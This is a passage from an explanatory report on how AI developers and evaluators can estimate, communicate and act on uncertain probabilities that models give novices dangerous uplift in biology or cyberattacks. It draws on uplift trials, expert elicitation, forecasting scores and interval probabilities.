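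None of these sources, such as weather services, had much to gain from a low number. An AI developer does, because a product launch may depend on it. If a developer publishes a 4% probability of dangerous uplift, just below its own 5% cut-off, some readers will be suspicious however openly it states the uncertainty. A vague label would not remove that suspicion and would make it harder to check. If the van der Bles results carry over, wording such as "cannot be ruled out" may also reduce trust in developers more than a range would.

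### The case for words

People giving a probability often prefer words, while people receiving one often prefer numbers. The psychologists Ido Erev and Brent Cohen called this the preference paradox in 1990. One bad reason for preferring to give words is that a forecaster who wrote "a fair chance" can reinterpret the phrase after the event, so nobody can prove them wrong. But an evaluator may also sincerely feel that they have no number in mind and that inventing one would misrepresent what they know.

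Kent disliked vague phrases and called the colleagues who defended them "poets". One poet accused him of trying to give language "a bogus precision". Kent conceded that the poets' best argument was about readers. If many readers are poets too, they may understand a writer who gives a general impression but not one who works hard to convey an exact probability.

Some evidence also suggests that people are more overconfident when they give estimates as numbers. In a second experiment, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser asked officials and online participants 35 questions about foreign affairs, and randomly assigned them to answer with percentages or with seven verbal terms. Those who used percentages claimed more certainty than their knowledge justified, and the effect was largest among the people who were worst at the task. The researchers had suggested beforehand that this might happen because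 someone who feels nearly sure may start at 100% and come down to 95%, whereas someone using words may choose "very likely", which covers probabilities as low as 80%.

A later, larger study makes this look less serious. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected more than 60,000 judgments from 1,894 military and civilian officials from over forty countries. When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. When they called a statement "almost certain", it was true 68% of the time. Statements they rated at 10% were true 32% of the time, while those they called a "remote chance" were true only 12% of the time. This is only weak evidence that words work better for small risks, because only some of the surveys used words, so the two groups of judgments did not cover the same questions. Friedman concludes that the choice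 between words and numbers made no meaningful difference to overconfidence.

Better vocabularies can remove some of the confusion. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the Communication of Uncertainty in Climate Science and Intelligence Analysis*, based the ranges for verbal terms on how people actually use them, not on a committee's decision. Readers understood these terms better than the official ones. An evaluator who wants to keep "low" and "very low" could build a scale this way, but it would need much finer divisions near zero than climate scientists or intelligence agencies have usually wanted.

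An evaluator can use a word and a number together, as in "unlikely (about 5%)". This serves both readers who skim and readers who calculate, and Budescu's experiments suggest that the number makes the word clearer. The evaluator should state separately how good the evidence is.

### From students to specialist staff

A large developer or cloud host has staff who can calculate a cost-loss ratio, so it should be less prone than LeClerc's students to skipping a worthwhile precaution. It also has weeks to decide. The road-salting experiment therefore probably exaggerates how badly these deployers would use the information they get, though it does not show whether a number would help specialists more or less than it helped students.

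Expertise protects readers less against vague words. The office that wrote the Yugoslavia estimate had issued 28 others in about five months, but its board members had not noticed that they meant different things by "serious possibility". The analysts and policy officers in Wark's survey wrote or read such phrases in their work, and they also disagreed about what this one meant. A specialist at a cloud host has no better way than anyone else to find out what probability Anthropic means by "low but not negligible".

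Specialists aren't always good at judging probabilities either. The officials in Friedman's 2025 study were about as overconfident as people recruited online, and most would have scored better by answering 50% to every question. They also tended to overestimate the chance that whatever statement they were shown was true. When Friedman gave half of them a statement and the other half its opposite, the average probabilities added up to 110% instead of 100%. A deployer's staff might therefore judge a model to be more dangerous when asked how likely it is to be dangerous than when asked how likely it is to be safe, so they should try both questions.

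These were quick survey answers, and organisations can do better. Friedman cites an analysis of 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit that were too cautious rather than too confident, perhaps because of how the organisation reviewed its work. Training also helps. Officials who spent two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence had an average Brier score of 0.274, against 0.291 for the others (lower is better).

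Small deployers without specialist staff are more like the students, but they have less chance to learn from their decisions. The students made 120 decisions and found out each morning whether the roads had frozen, whereas a deployer makes a few such decisions a year and may never find out whether the uplift was real.

Organisations that publish uncertain forecasts often don't check how people read them. *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures* (2025), a review of earlier reviews, notes that climate services seldom systematically assess whether their new formats work. An AI developer could run an inexpensive first check by repeating Wark's survey with its own labels. It could ask a few dozen cloud hosts, officials and customers what percentage they think "low" means, and include answer choices well below 10%.

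## How can a probability of uplift be estimated, and how far can it be trusted?

The 0.36 probability in the invented trial comes from eight successes, three among the 100 people without the model and five among the 100 with it. Calculating a probability from those counts is quick. Evaluators also have to reconcile real trials that disagree, work out what a test score means for an attack, and ask experts about events that have never happened. The results of these steps are much harder to check than the calculation.

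### From eight successes to 0.36

The evaluator must first assume how likely different success rates were before the trial. A common choice, called a uniform prior, treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely in each group. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities with new evidence, combines this assumption with the counts. The average estimated success rate is then 4 in 102 (3.9%) without the model and 6 in 102 (5.9%) with it, though a range of rates around each average remains plausible.

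It is easiest to work with the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two rates, which is 0 if the model makes no difference and about 0.69 if it doubles success. After the trial, this logarithm has a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.67, and its distribution is close to a bell curve. The probability that the model multiplies success by at least k is therefore about

1 − Φ((ln k − 0.45) / 0.67)

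where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations from the mean. A doubling is a little over a third of a standard deviation above the mean, and about 36% of the curve is higher than that. An exact calculation, without the bell curve, gives about 0.35.

| Size of uplift | Probability before the trial | Probability after the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Any increase | 0.50 | 0.75 |
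| At least double | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| At least triple | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| At least fivefold | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The trial made a modest uplift more likely and a very large one less likely. The middle column also shows that a uniform prior isn't neutral. It gives a fivefold increase a 10% chance before anyone has tested the model, and it treats a 90% success rate as being as plausible as 3%, which is unreasonable for a difficult task. With so few successes, a different prior can change the estimate a lot, as the earlier figures of 0.10 and 0.44 showed.

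A conventional report of this trial would say "no significant uplift". If the model made no difference, chance alone would put at least five of the eight successes in the AI group about 36% of the time, far above the usual 5% limit. It is a coincidence that this figure is also 0.36. It is calculated by assuming that the model makes no difference, so it is not the probability that the model is dangerous.

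A result can become statistically significant even as the estimated probability of dangerous uplift falls. Suppose a trial ten times as large produced the same success rates, 30 in 1,000 without the model and 50 in 1,000 with it. The difference would now be significant, and the probability that the model helps at all would rise from 0.75 to 0.99. But the probability that it at least doubles the success rate would fall from 0.36 to 0.20, because the larger trial is better evidence that the ratio is near 1.7.

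An evaluator would need about 750 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 3% to 6%, and trials of that size are expensive.

### A laboratory trial with few successes

The closest real equivalent is an eight-week trial that Hong and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. Only nine of the 153 novices succeeded, four with AI and five without. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

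Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. It assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related and that some people are better than others at every task, so results on the easier tasks help to estimate the effect on the harder ones. The model gave a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, and the 1.42 mentioned earlier for a new task of the same general kind. These results call for some caution because they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, but the other models they tried gave broadly similar pooled results.

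The table also gives the probability of at least a doubling. This is calculated from the counts and the published intervals, assuming that the logarithm of the ratio follows a bell curve.

| Evidence used | AI helps at all | AI at least doubles success |
|---|---|---|
| Completions of the core sequence only | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| All tasks, estimate for the core sequence | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| All tasks, estimate for a new task of this kind | 0.86 | 0.13 |

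Including the other tasks reverses the conclusion about whether AI helps, but hardly changes the one about whether it doubles success on the core sequence. In the invented example, Deployer B has a threshold of 0.10, so it would stay open at 0.07 and restrict at 0.13. It would therefore have to decide whether it cares about this sequence or about similar work in general.

Counting only completions also misses speed and partial progress. On the task of keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group got that far. The probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Speed and partial progress matter because a real attacker could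 keep working after eight weeks.

### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

The trial's result could mean that laboratory skill is hard to learn from text, in which case better models would change little. Or it could mean that the models of mid-2025 gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND of participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

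They focused on a task in which participants had to assemble pieces of DNA. Before starting the lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set and the right method for joining them, and they could make both choices at a computer. The original study had recorded that 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials requested the right ones. Since only 12 of them finished the task, the hands-on work looked like the main obstacle.

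But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, of which only some were right. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. Only the other 29 could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 of them did. The success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41%, about twice the 21% based on the original coding.

If all 60 had received correct advice and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 of the 77 people with AI would have finished this task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Of the 29 who had the right materials and method, 17 still failed, so better advice would not have removed the practical difficulty.

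Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope much better with badly written questions. They expect that future trials could find greater uplift. Their findings concern the models' advice rather than how well novices perform with it. Even so, the 2025 result is a poor guide to what a 2026 model would do, because the trial's low success rate depended partly on a weakness that developers have since fixed.

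### Larger effects at a computer

Studies done entirely at a computer have found much larger effects. Zhang and colleagues gave novices up to 13 hours for the most involved problems, and the group with AI did better on seven of eight sets of tests. The table compares some of their average scores with success rates from the laboratory.

| Task | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |
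| Laboratory, growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.2 |
| Computer, Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Computer, Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
| Computer, a biology coding exercise | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 |
| Computer, a long virology design problem | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 |

On the two named tests, novices with AI also outscored experts who had only the internet. The experts averaged 22.2% and 31.0%, though they had at most half an hour per question.

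The exception in the last row shows how much the baseline matters. Everyone working on that problem received the paper explaining the underlying method, so the control group already had what an AI might have found for them. The result is weaker than the others because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

The odds ratio for all the tests together is 4.16, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Starting from 5% accuracy, the bottom of that interval is a 2.4-fold increase, so the probability that AI at least doubled accuracy on these tests is above 97%. The corresponding probability for the laboratory was between 7% and 13%. Participants in both studies used models from about the same time.

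The interval may be too narrow for novices in general. Only ten people, none with a scientific background, took the written tests, each doing some questions with AI and some without. Another 47, with technical backgrounds, did the coding and design problems. Collecting many answers from a few people gives a more reliable estimate for those people than for everyone else. But the direction of the result agrees with AISI's study of laboratory protocols and Anthropic's trial of written plans, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

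Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking what any safety evaluation measured and which claims that supports. The computer studies support the claim that AI gives novices knowledge they lacked, but they don't show that novices can use that knowledge. The laboratory trial suggests that in 2025 most could not. When a harmful task happens entirely at a computer, such as breaking into a network, knowledge should be easier to put into practice, so an evaluator has less reason to discount the result of a computer study.

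### Lower bounds and old models

Both studies probably understate what the models could contribute. Models working alone outscored novices using them on two biology tests, by 49.2% to 25.3% and by 60.5% to 42.2%. In the laboratory study, 40% of participants with AI never uploaded a picture, although judging the health of cells is largely visual. All participants had received only four hours of training in using AI.

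Capability elicitation was therefore weak in both studies. A test shows that a model can help the participants at least as much as measured. More skilled people, or people with better tools around the model, may get more help. For this reason, Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. However, people in their trial who used AI more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

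A lower bound on the model's help is also not a lower bound on an attacker's success. Hong and colleagues paid participants, gave them an equipped laboratory and all the materials, and split the work into separate tasks that nobody had to combine. A real novice would have to obtain the laboratory, materials and funding, and combine the tasks, without attracting attention.

The evidence also weakens with time. Participants in the laboratory trial got access to GPT-5 only about two weeks before the trial ended, and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, and the reanalysis followed nine months later. An evaluator asked about a model released today has to estimate how much that model differs from the ones in the trial.

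That estimate can change the probability more than the trial did. The starting probability that AI at least doubles success on a new task of this kind is 13%. If the evaluator has no idea whether a newer model's uplift is higher or lower, but thinks it could differ by a factor of about 2.2 in either direction, the probability rises to about 24%, because the wider range puts more of the possibilities above a doubling. If the evaluator also expects the newer model to raise the ratio by about a fifth, the probability becomes about 38%.

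Deployer B should then restrict, and the probability is close to the 0.40 threshold at which Deployer A should too. The probability nearly tripled without another trial, because the evaluator took the age of the evidence into account. This is a reason to date an estimate and name the models it is based on.

### From test scores to damage

No trial can measure uplift for a real attack, or for a model that does not yet exist. Risk modellers therefore break an attack into steps and ask specialists how AI would change each one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adapts this approach from industries such as nuclear power. The method is meant to produce statements of the form "X% probability of more than $Y in yearly damage", which give the probability that harm, rather than uplift, exceeds a threshold. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity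 Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

The researchers begin with a scenario that specifies an attacker, a target and a general method, such as a criminal group that holds a small company's data to ransom. They calculate the expected yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They first estimate these quantities for a world without useful AI, using crime statistics and case studies, and an outside specialist reviews the estimates.

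An attempt succeeds only if every step succeeds. In the ransom scenario, nine uncertain steps have baseline probabilities between 50% and 90%, each of which assumes that the previous step worked. Multiplied together, they give a 6.4% chance of overall success. If AI raised each probability by a tenth, for example from 50% to 55%, the overall chance would more than double, to about 15%. Errors compound in the same way, so experts who slightly overestimate AI's help at every step can more than double the estimated chance of success.

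Murray and colleagues used benchmark scores to include AI in the calculation. They took two sets of 40 tasks, one of security puzzles (Cybench) and one of real software flaws that had earned their finders a reward (BountyBench), ranked the tasks by difficulty, and picked five from each set. They then asked experts how each part of the attack would change if criminals had an AI that could solve every task up to a given level of difficulty.

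This stage, called expert elicitation, is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists. For each question, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies within those limits. The experts then discuss their disagreements and answer again separately. The ransom scenario alone required 50 such answers from each expert in each round. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part.

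The last stage combines the experts' answers in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked quantities in which the probabilities for each quantity depend on those that feed into it. A computer repeatedly picks an expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's range, and multiplies the values to get a yearly damage figure. The share of results above a given figure is the probability that damage exceeds it. Taking all the values in each draw from one expert prevents a pessimist's answers from offsetting an optimist's.

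Murray and colleagues estimated that the best AI of October 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most for phishing by amateurs. They found no general tendency for AI to help weak attackers more than strong ones. No one part of the calculation consistently contributed most to the increase, since AI sometimes raised the number of attacks and sometimes their success rate or the damage they did.

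Part of the estimated decrease in the two exceptions, espionage by top state agencies and ransom attacks on large companies, is a product of the method. The nine experts had answered questions about only one scenario. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts. The simulated answers suggested that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. Their ranges also tended to be narrower than the baseline's, which by itself lowered the estimated average damage.

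The researchers could compare real and simulated experts on the ransom scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When each group's estimates were multiplied together, the resulting figures for how much AI increases total damage could differ by more than a factor of ten.

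The human experts' estimates also had problems. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Experts furthest from the group's average should have given wider ranges, and some did, but the ranges of others were hardly any wider. In the combined human estimate, a few extreme outcomes pulled the average damage above three quarters of the simulated outcomes. A deployer would therefore get very different numbers from the same model depending on whether it asked for "typical" or expected damage.

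Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures in decisions for now. They assume in their models that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders do not adapt, so the models fit Deployer C better than a company with working filters. The models are mainly useful for locating disagreements. A security specialist who thinks the total is too high can find the step responsible, change it and see whether the result still matters. The mapping also lets an evaluator look up a newer AI model's score without questioning the experts again, but only until AI models can solve the hardest task on the list.

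### What forecasters got wrong

All these models use specialists' judgements, so the quality of those judgements matters. Some of the specialists' forecasts about AI and biology can already be checked against what happened.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but tests showed that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

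Forecasters made the opposite mistake about the laboratory trial. Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 77 people how many novices would complete the core tasks.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters underestimated what models could do in a test and overestimated what people could do with them. Correcting only for the first error, by assuming that experts always underestimate AI, would make the second one worse. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, were furthest off, but there were only 17 of them and the differences between groups could be due to chance.

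The trial changed people's opinions about the wider danger only a little. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

That 0.3% is hard to reconcile with the first survey. Experts there had said the risk would be about 1.5% if AI matched the virologists, and AI had done so months before Parry and colleagues asked their question. Yet their respondents gave the same figure that the earlier experts had given without assuming anything about AI. The surveys had different respondents and slightly different definitions of an outbreak, so this doesn't prove inconsistency. But it suggests that experts' estimates of the risk if AI gained a capability may differ from their estimates once AI has it. Developers rely on the first kind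 of estimate when they set capability thresholds.

Agreement is also weak evidence that an estimate is right. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's model of lone attackers, in which AI's help adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Their median estimates were similar to his, but they had read his report, and people tend to stay close to a number they have just read.

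After learning the 2025 result, forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. Both forecasts are still unresolved. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%, but that range shows how much the forecasters agreed, not how far the result might fall from 7%. With 77 people and a true rate of 7%, chance alone could produce an observed rate anywhere from about 3% to 13%. The forecasters also answered before the reanalysis showed how many failures began with bad advice that newer models no longer give, so 7% now looks low.

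### Keeping score

Forecasts of trials can be graded with the Brier score, the squared error that Friedman and colleagues used for the Good Judgment Project. Someone who gave the AI group an 80% chance of outperforming the other on the core tasks would have scored 0.64, because it did not outperform. Someone who said 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better because lower scores mean smaller errors.

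The score rewards honesty. If an evaluator believes the probability is p but reports q, the score they should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right is the same whatever the evaluator reports, and the second is smallest when they report what they believe. An evaluator who believes the probability is 0.36 but reports 0.20 to please a product team worsens their expected score by 0.0256. That is small for one forecast, but it adds up if they do it every time and someone keeps a record.

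Such records exist for general forecasting. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that the best AI model tested had a Brier score of 0.101, modestly behind superforecasters. A forecaster who was off by 32 percentage points every time would score roughly the same. The Forecasting Research Institute has since announced that several models are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that this compares constantly improving models with human forecasts collected once, in 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but a comparison with newly collected human forecasts would settle the question.

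This bears on the cyber study's simulated experts. If AI models forecast about as well as the best people, using them to answer thousands of questions is reasonable, and better than relying on nine overworked specialists. But the models' scores come from questions with known answers. Nobody knows how many criminals would start attacking companies if AI improved by a given amount, so a good general record supports those estimates only indirectly.

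Evaluators could build a track record by forecasting the results of their own and other people's uplift trials. Gross errors would show up quickly, but moderate ones would take many forecasts to detect. Suppose an evaluator gives a 36% probability to events that happen 25% of the time, which is enough to mislead a deployer with a threshold of 30%. It would take about 110 such forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting the error. Weather forecasters can collect that many in a few months, but nobody runs 110 uplift trials, so evaluators would also have to forecast smaller questions, such as when a model will pass a given test or how many participants will finish a given step.

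For catastrophes, no feasible record would be long enough to check a probability estimate. The two yearly risks from the epidemic survey, 0.3% and 1.5%, differ by a factor of five, which would change many deployers' decisions. Yet ten years without an epidemic would have a probability of 97% under the lower estimate and 86% under the higher one, so they would only slightly favour the lower. Someone who began with no preference between the two would need about 250 years without an epidemic to become 95% sure that the lower one was right, and the AI models in question would be obsolete within the first two or three.

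## What can be reported when no single probability is justified?

For some questions about uplift, evaluators can do little more than guess. Two of them could assign probabilities of 0.05 and 0.60 based on the same evidence and have no way to settle who is closer. An evaluator who cannot justify a single number can report how much of the uncertainty is ignorance, give a range of probabilities, or state separately how good the evidence is.

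### Chance and ignorance

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses a six-sided die to illustrate the problem. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, and want to know the probability of rolling a star. It is at least 1/6, because you have seen one star, and at most 4/6, because all three hidden faces could have stars too. A reasonable guess is 1/3, the proportion of the faces you have seen that have stars.

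Suppose you are about to roll a die whose faces you have not seen. Your uncertainty about the result comes partly from chance, which would remain even if you had seen every face, and partly from ignorance, which you could remove by inspecting the die. In an uplift trial, chance affects which participants succeed. Evaluators are also ignorant of how closely the harmless task resembles the real one, and of what the model would have produced with better prompts. Recruiting more participants reduces the uncertainty due to chance but not the uncertainty due to ignorance.

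Lohn recommends two measures from a theory developed by the mathematicians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim. Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against the claim. For the star, Belief is 1/6 and Plausibility is 4/6, and the gap between them measures ignorance. If you had seen every face, both would equal the ordinary probability.

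A single probability does not show this gap. In one survey, a group worried about AI put the probability that it causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.25. Lohn describes two very different states of evidence that could each lead to that number.

| Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

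In the first row, the experts know everything relevant and still see a one-in-four risk, while in the second they know almost nothing. Lohn gets the probability by dividing the evidence for the claim by the total evidence for and against it, which assumes that the missing evidence would split the same way. Dividing the ignorance equally between the two sides would give about 0.50 in the second row, and 0.42 instead of 0.33 for the die. If the two figures for the die were probabilities of dangerous uplift, Deployer A, with its threshold of 0.40, would restrict at 0.42 and stay open at 0.33.

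Lohn suggests measuring the gap by asking experts how strong the evidence for a risk is and how strong the evidence against it is. These questions would be easy to add to any survey about uplift. But the answers would still be guesses, and Lohn acknowledges they might be less accurate than probabilities, which analysts have more practice giving.

Combining several experts' answers is harder. Suppose one expert assigns 15% to a catastrophe and another assigns 20%. If they don't know how to assign the rest, their combined Belief is 0.32 and their Plausibility is 1. If they assign the remaining 85% and 80% to no catastrophe, the result depends on the rule used to combine them. Dempster's rule discards the combinations in which the experts contradict each other and scales up the remainder, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.042. Yager's rule counts the contradictions as ignorance, which gives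 a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32.

Dempster's rule can also produce absurd results. In an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure that it is concussion, and each gives a brain tumour a 1% chance. The rule discards everything they disagree about, so the combined estimate is 100% for a tumour. Lohn concedes that the "strange and varied outcomes" of these rules are an important shortcoming.

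Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence, but specialists on uplift have mostly read the same few trials. In that case, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which works somewhat like averaging. In one of the brief's examples, two experts have Beliefs of 0.045 and 0.06. Pooling gives 0.052, but Dempster's rule gives 0.078 because it treats the second expert's answer as new evidence. The two questions are therefore more useful than the formulas for combining the answers, and an evaluator could publish each expert's answers without combining them.

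### Ranges of probability

An interval probability is a range, such as 0.05 to 0.60, for the probability of one event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes it as the opinions of a committee whose members each have a precise probability that fits the evidence. The interval runs from the lowest of these probabilities to the highest. It differs from the 95% intervals in the laboratory trial, which gave ranges for the size of the uplift.

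The main argument for intervals is that the same probability can rest on very different amounts of evidence. Someone who has watched a coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses has good reason to give heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss. Someone with a coin that may be biased either way might also say 0.5, but only because they have no evidence favouring either side. An interval can distinguish these cases, with 0.5 for the first coin and 0 to 1 for the second.

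Many people seem to avoid bets with unknown odds. In a problem from the economist Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the opposite.

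Combining precise estimates can also produce an interval. Suppose a model is dangerous only if it helps with both planning and laboratory work, and an evaluator estimates a 0.6 probability that it helps with planning and a 0.5 probability that it helps with laboratory work. If the two are independent, the probability of both is 0.30. If the evaluator has no idea how they are related, the probability of both could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. Reporting 0.30 would hide the unchecked assumption that they are independent.

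The width of an interval does not reliably measure how much evidence there is. If two equally reliable witnesses contradict each other, the interval is wide even though their testimony has added evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* gives a related example about tennis, from the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin. You might give a player a 50% chance of winning because the opponents are evenly matched, because you have never heard of either, or because you know that one is far better but not which. In the last case, learning which player is better would nearly settle the question. An evaluator who is missing a fact like this should name it, because a deployer may be able to find it out.

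### Likelihood and confidence

Climate scientists use one scale for how likely something is and another for how good the evidence is. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". Report authors choose a level by judging the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and how much experts agree. They should not treat confidence as a probability. "Low confidence" that a model is dangerous would mean that the case for this claim is weak, and the probability of danger could still be high or low.

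The guidance warns against using "about as likely as not", which means 33% to 66%, to express a lack of knowledge. Authors who know only whether an effect is positive or negative, or its order of magnitude, should report that and how confident they are. When they state a probability without a confidence level, readers should assume that confidence is high or very high. Under that convention, an evaluator who published 0.36 for the invented trial without a confidence level would greatly overstate the evidence.

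American intelligence agencies also separate the two scales. A 2015 directive on analytic standards bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse the two. The IPCC does combine them, as in its finding that 1983–2012 was "likely" the Northern Hemisphere's warmest 30-year period of the last 1,400 years (medium confidence).

Using two scales also causes problems. *Confident, likely, or both*, an analysis of three later IPCC reports, notes criticism that authors had applied the guidance inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales remained unclear. Part of the difficulty is that confidence depends on how precise a claim is. In *Climate Change Assessments*, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill give the example of a forecaster whose best estimate of the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.4 to 0.6. The forecaster is more confident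 that the probability lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and even more confident that it lies between 0.1 and 0.9. "Medium confidence" therefore means little unless the evaluator states the range it applies to.

### Acting on an interval

Suppose the evaluator of the invented trial has doubts about the task, the participants and the starting assumption, and cannot justify a range narrower than 0.05 to 0.60. Deployer C can still decide. Its threshold of 0.01 is below the whole range, so it should restrict. Even at 0.05, publishing the weights has an expected loss of 20, compared with a loss of 4 from holding them back. Deployer A's threshold of 0.40 and Deployer B's threshold of 0.10 both fall inside the range, so the range doesn't settle whether either should restrict.

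The evaluator can also use the interval to see where more work would help. Raising the lower end from 0.05 to 0.11 would settle B's decision, but lowering the upper end from 0.60 to 0.45 would not settle anyone's decision.

If A and B must act now, they need a rule. The simplest rules are to act on the worst probability in the range or on the average. The table uses the midpoint as the average and shows each deployer's expected loss if it stays open. Restricting gives a loss of 4.

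| Rule | Probability used | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.60 | 6.0, restrict | 24, restrict |
| Average | 0.325 | 3.25, stay open | 13, restrict |

The rules agree about B, whose losses are large enough for both to favour restricting. For A, the choice of rule decides the matter.

The worst-case rule is attractive when a mistake would be disastrous, but Bradley and colleagues consider it arguably too cautious because it depends on only one end of the range. An evaluator could make A restrict just by adding one more pessimistic assumption. The rule is also not always cautious about misuse, since restrictions can have bad worst cases too. If A's loss from restricting could be anywhere from 2 to 8, perhaps because it would delay medical research, A's worst case would be 8 with the restriction and 6 without it, so A would not restrict.

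One compromise is to weight the worst and best cases. A would restrict if it gave the worst case more than about 64% of the weight. This lets A choose how cautious to be, but the evidence doesn't determine which weight to use.

Brian Hill, who co-wrote *Climate Change Assessments*, has proposed that decisions with higher stakes should require more confidence, and therefore a wider range. Suppose the evaluator reports 0.30 to 0.38 with low confidence, 0.15 to 0.50 with medium confidence and 0.05 to 0.60 with high confidence. A has the least to lose, so it could use the narrowest range. Even the highest value in that range, 0.38, is below A's threshold, so A would stay open. B would use the middle range and C the widest, and both would restrict.

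Hill's approach depends on the size of the stakes as well as their ratio, while the cost-loss rule depends only on the ratio, C/L. Multiplying every cost and loss by 100,000 leaves C/L unchanged, so the cost-loss rule gives the same answer for a nuclear plant as for riding a bus without a ticket. Bradley and colleagues think it is reasonable to be more careful about the plant.

The weak point is deciding how much confidence each range deserves. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a critique of this proposal, argues that climate scientists rarely have a full set of probability estimates to sort, and that nobody has a principled way to rank them. Uplift evaluators have the same problem. They can calculate 0.10, 0.36 and 0.44 under different assumptions, but they have to use judgment to decide whether the assumption behind 0.44 belongs in the medium-confidence range. An evaluator who knows the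 deployers' thresholds could also choose the ranges to get a particular decision.

### Paying for more evidence

A and B could instead wait for the larger trial described earlier, which would flag 90% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones. Updating both ends of the interval gives the following results.

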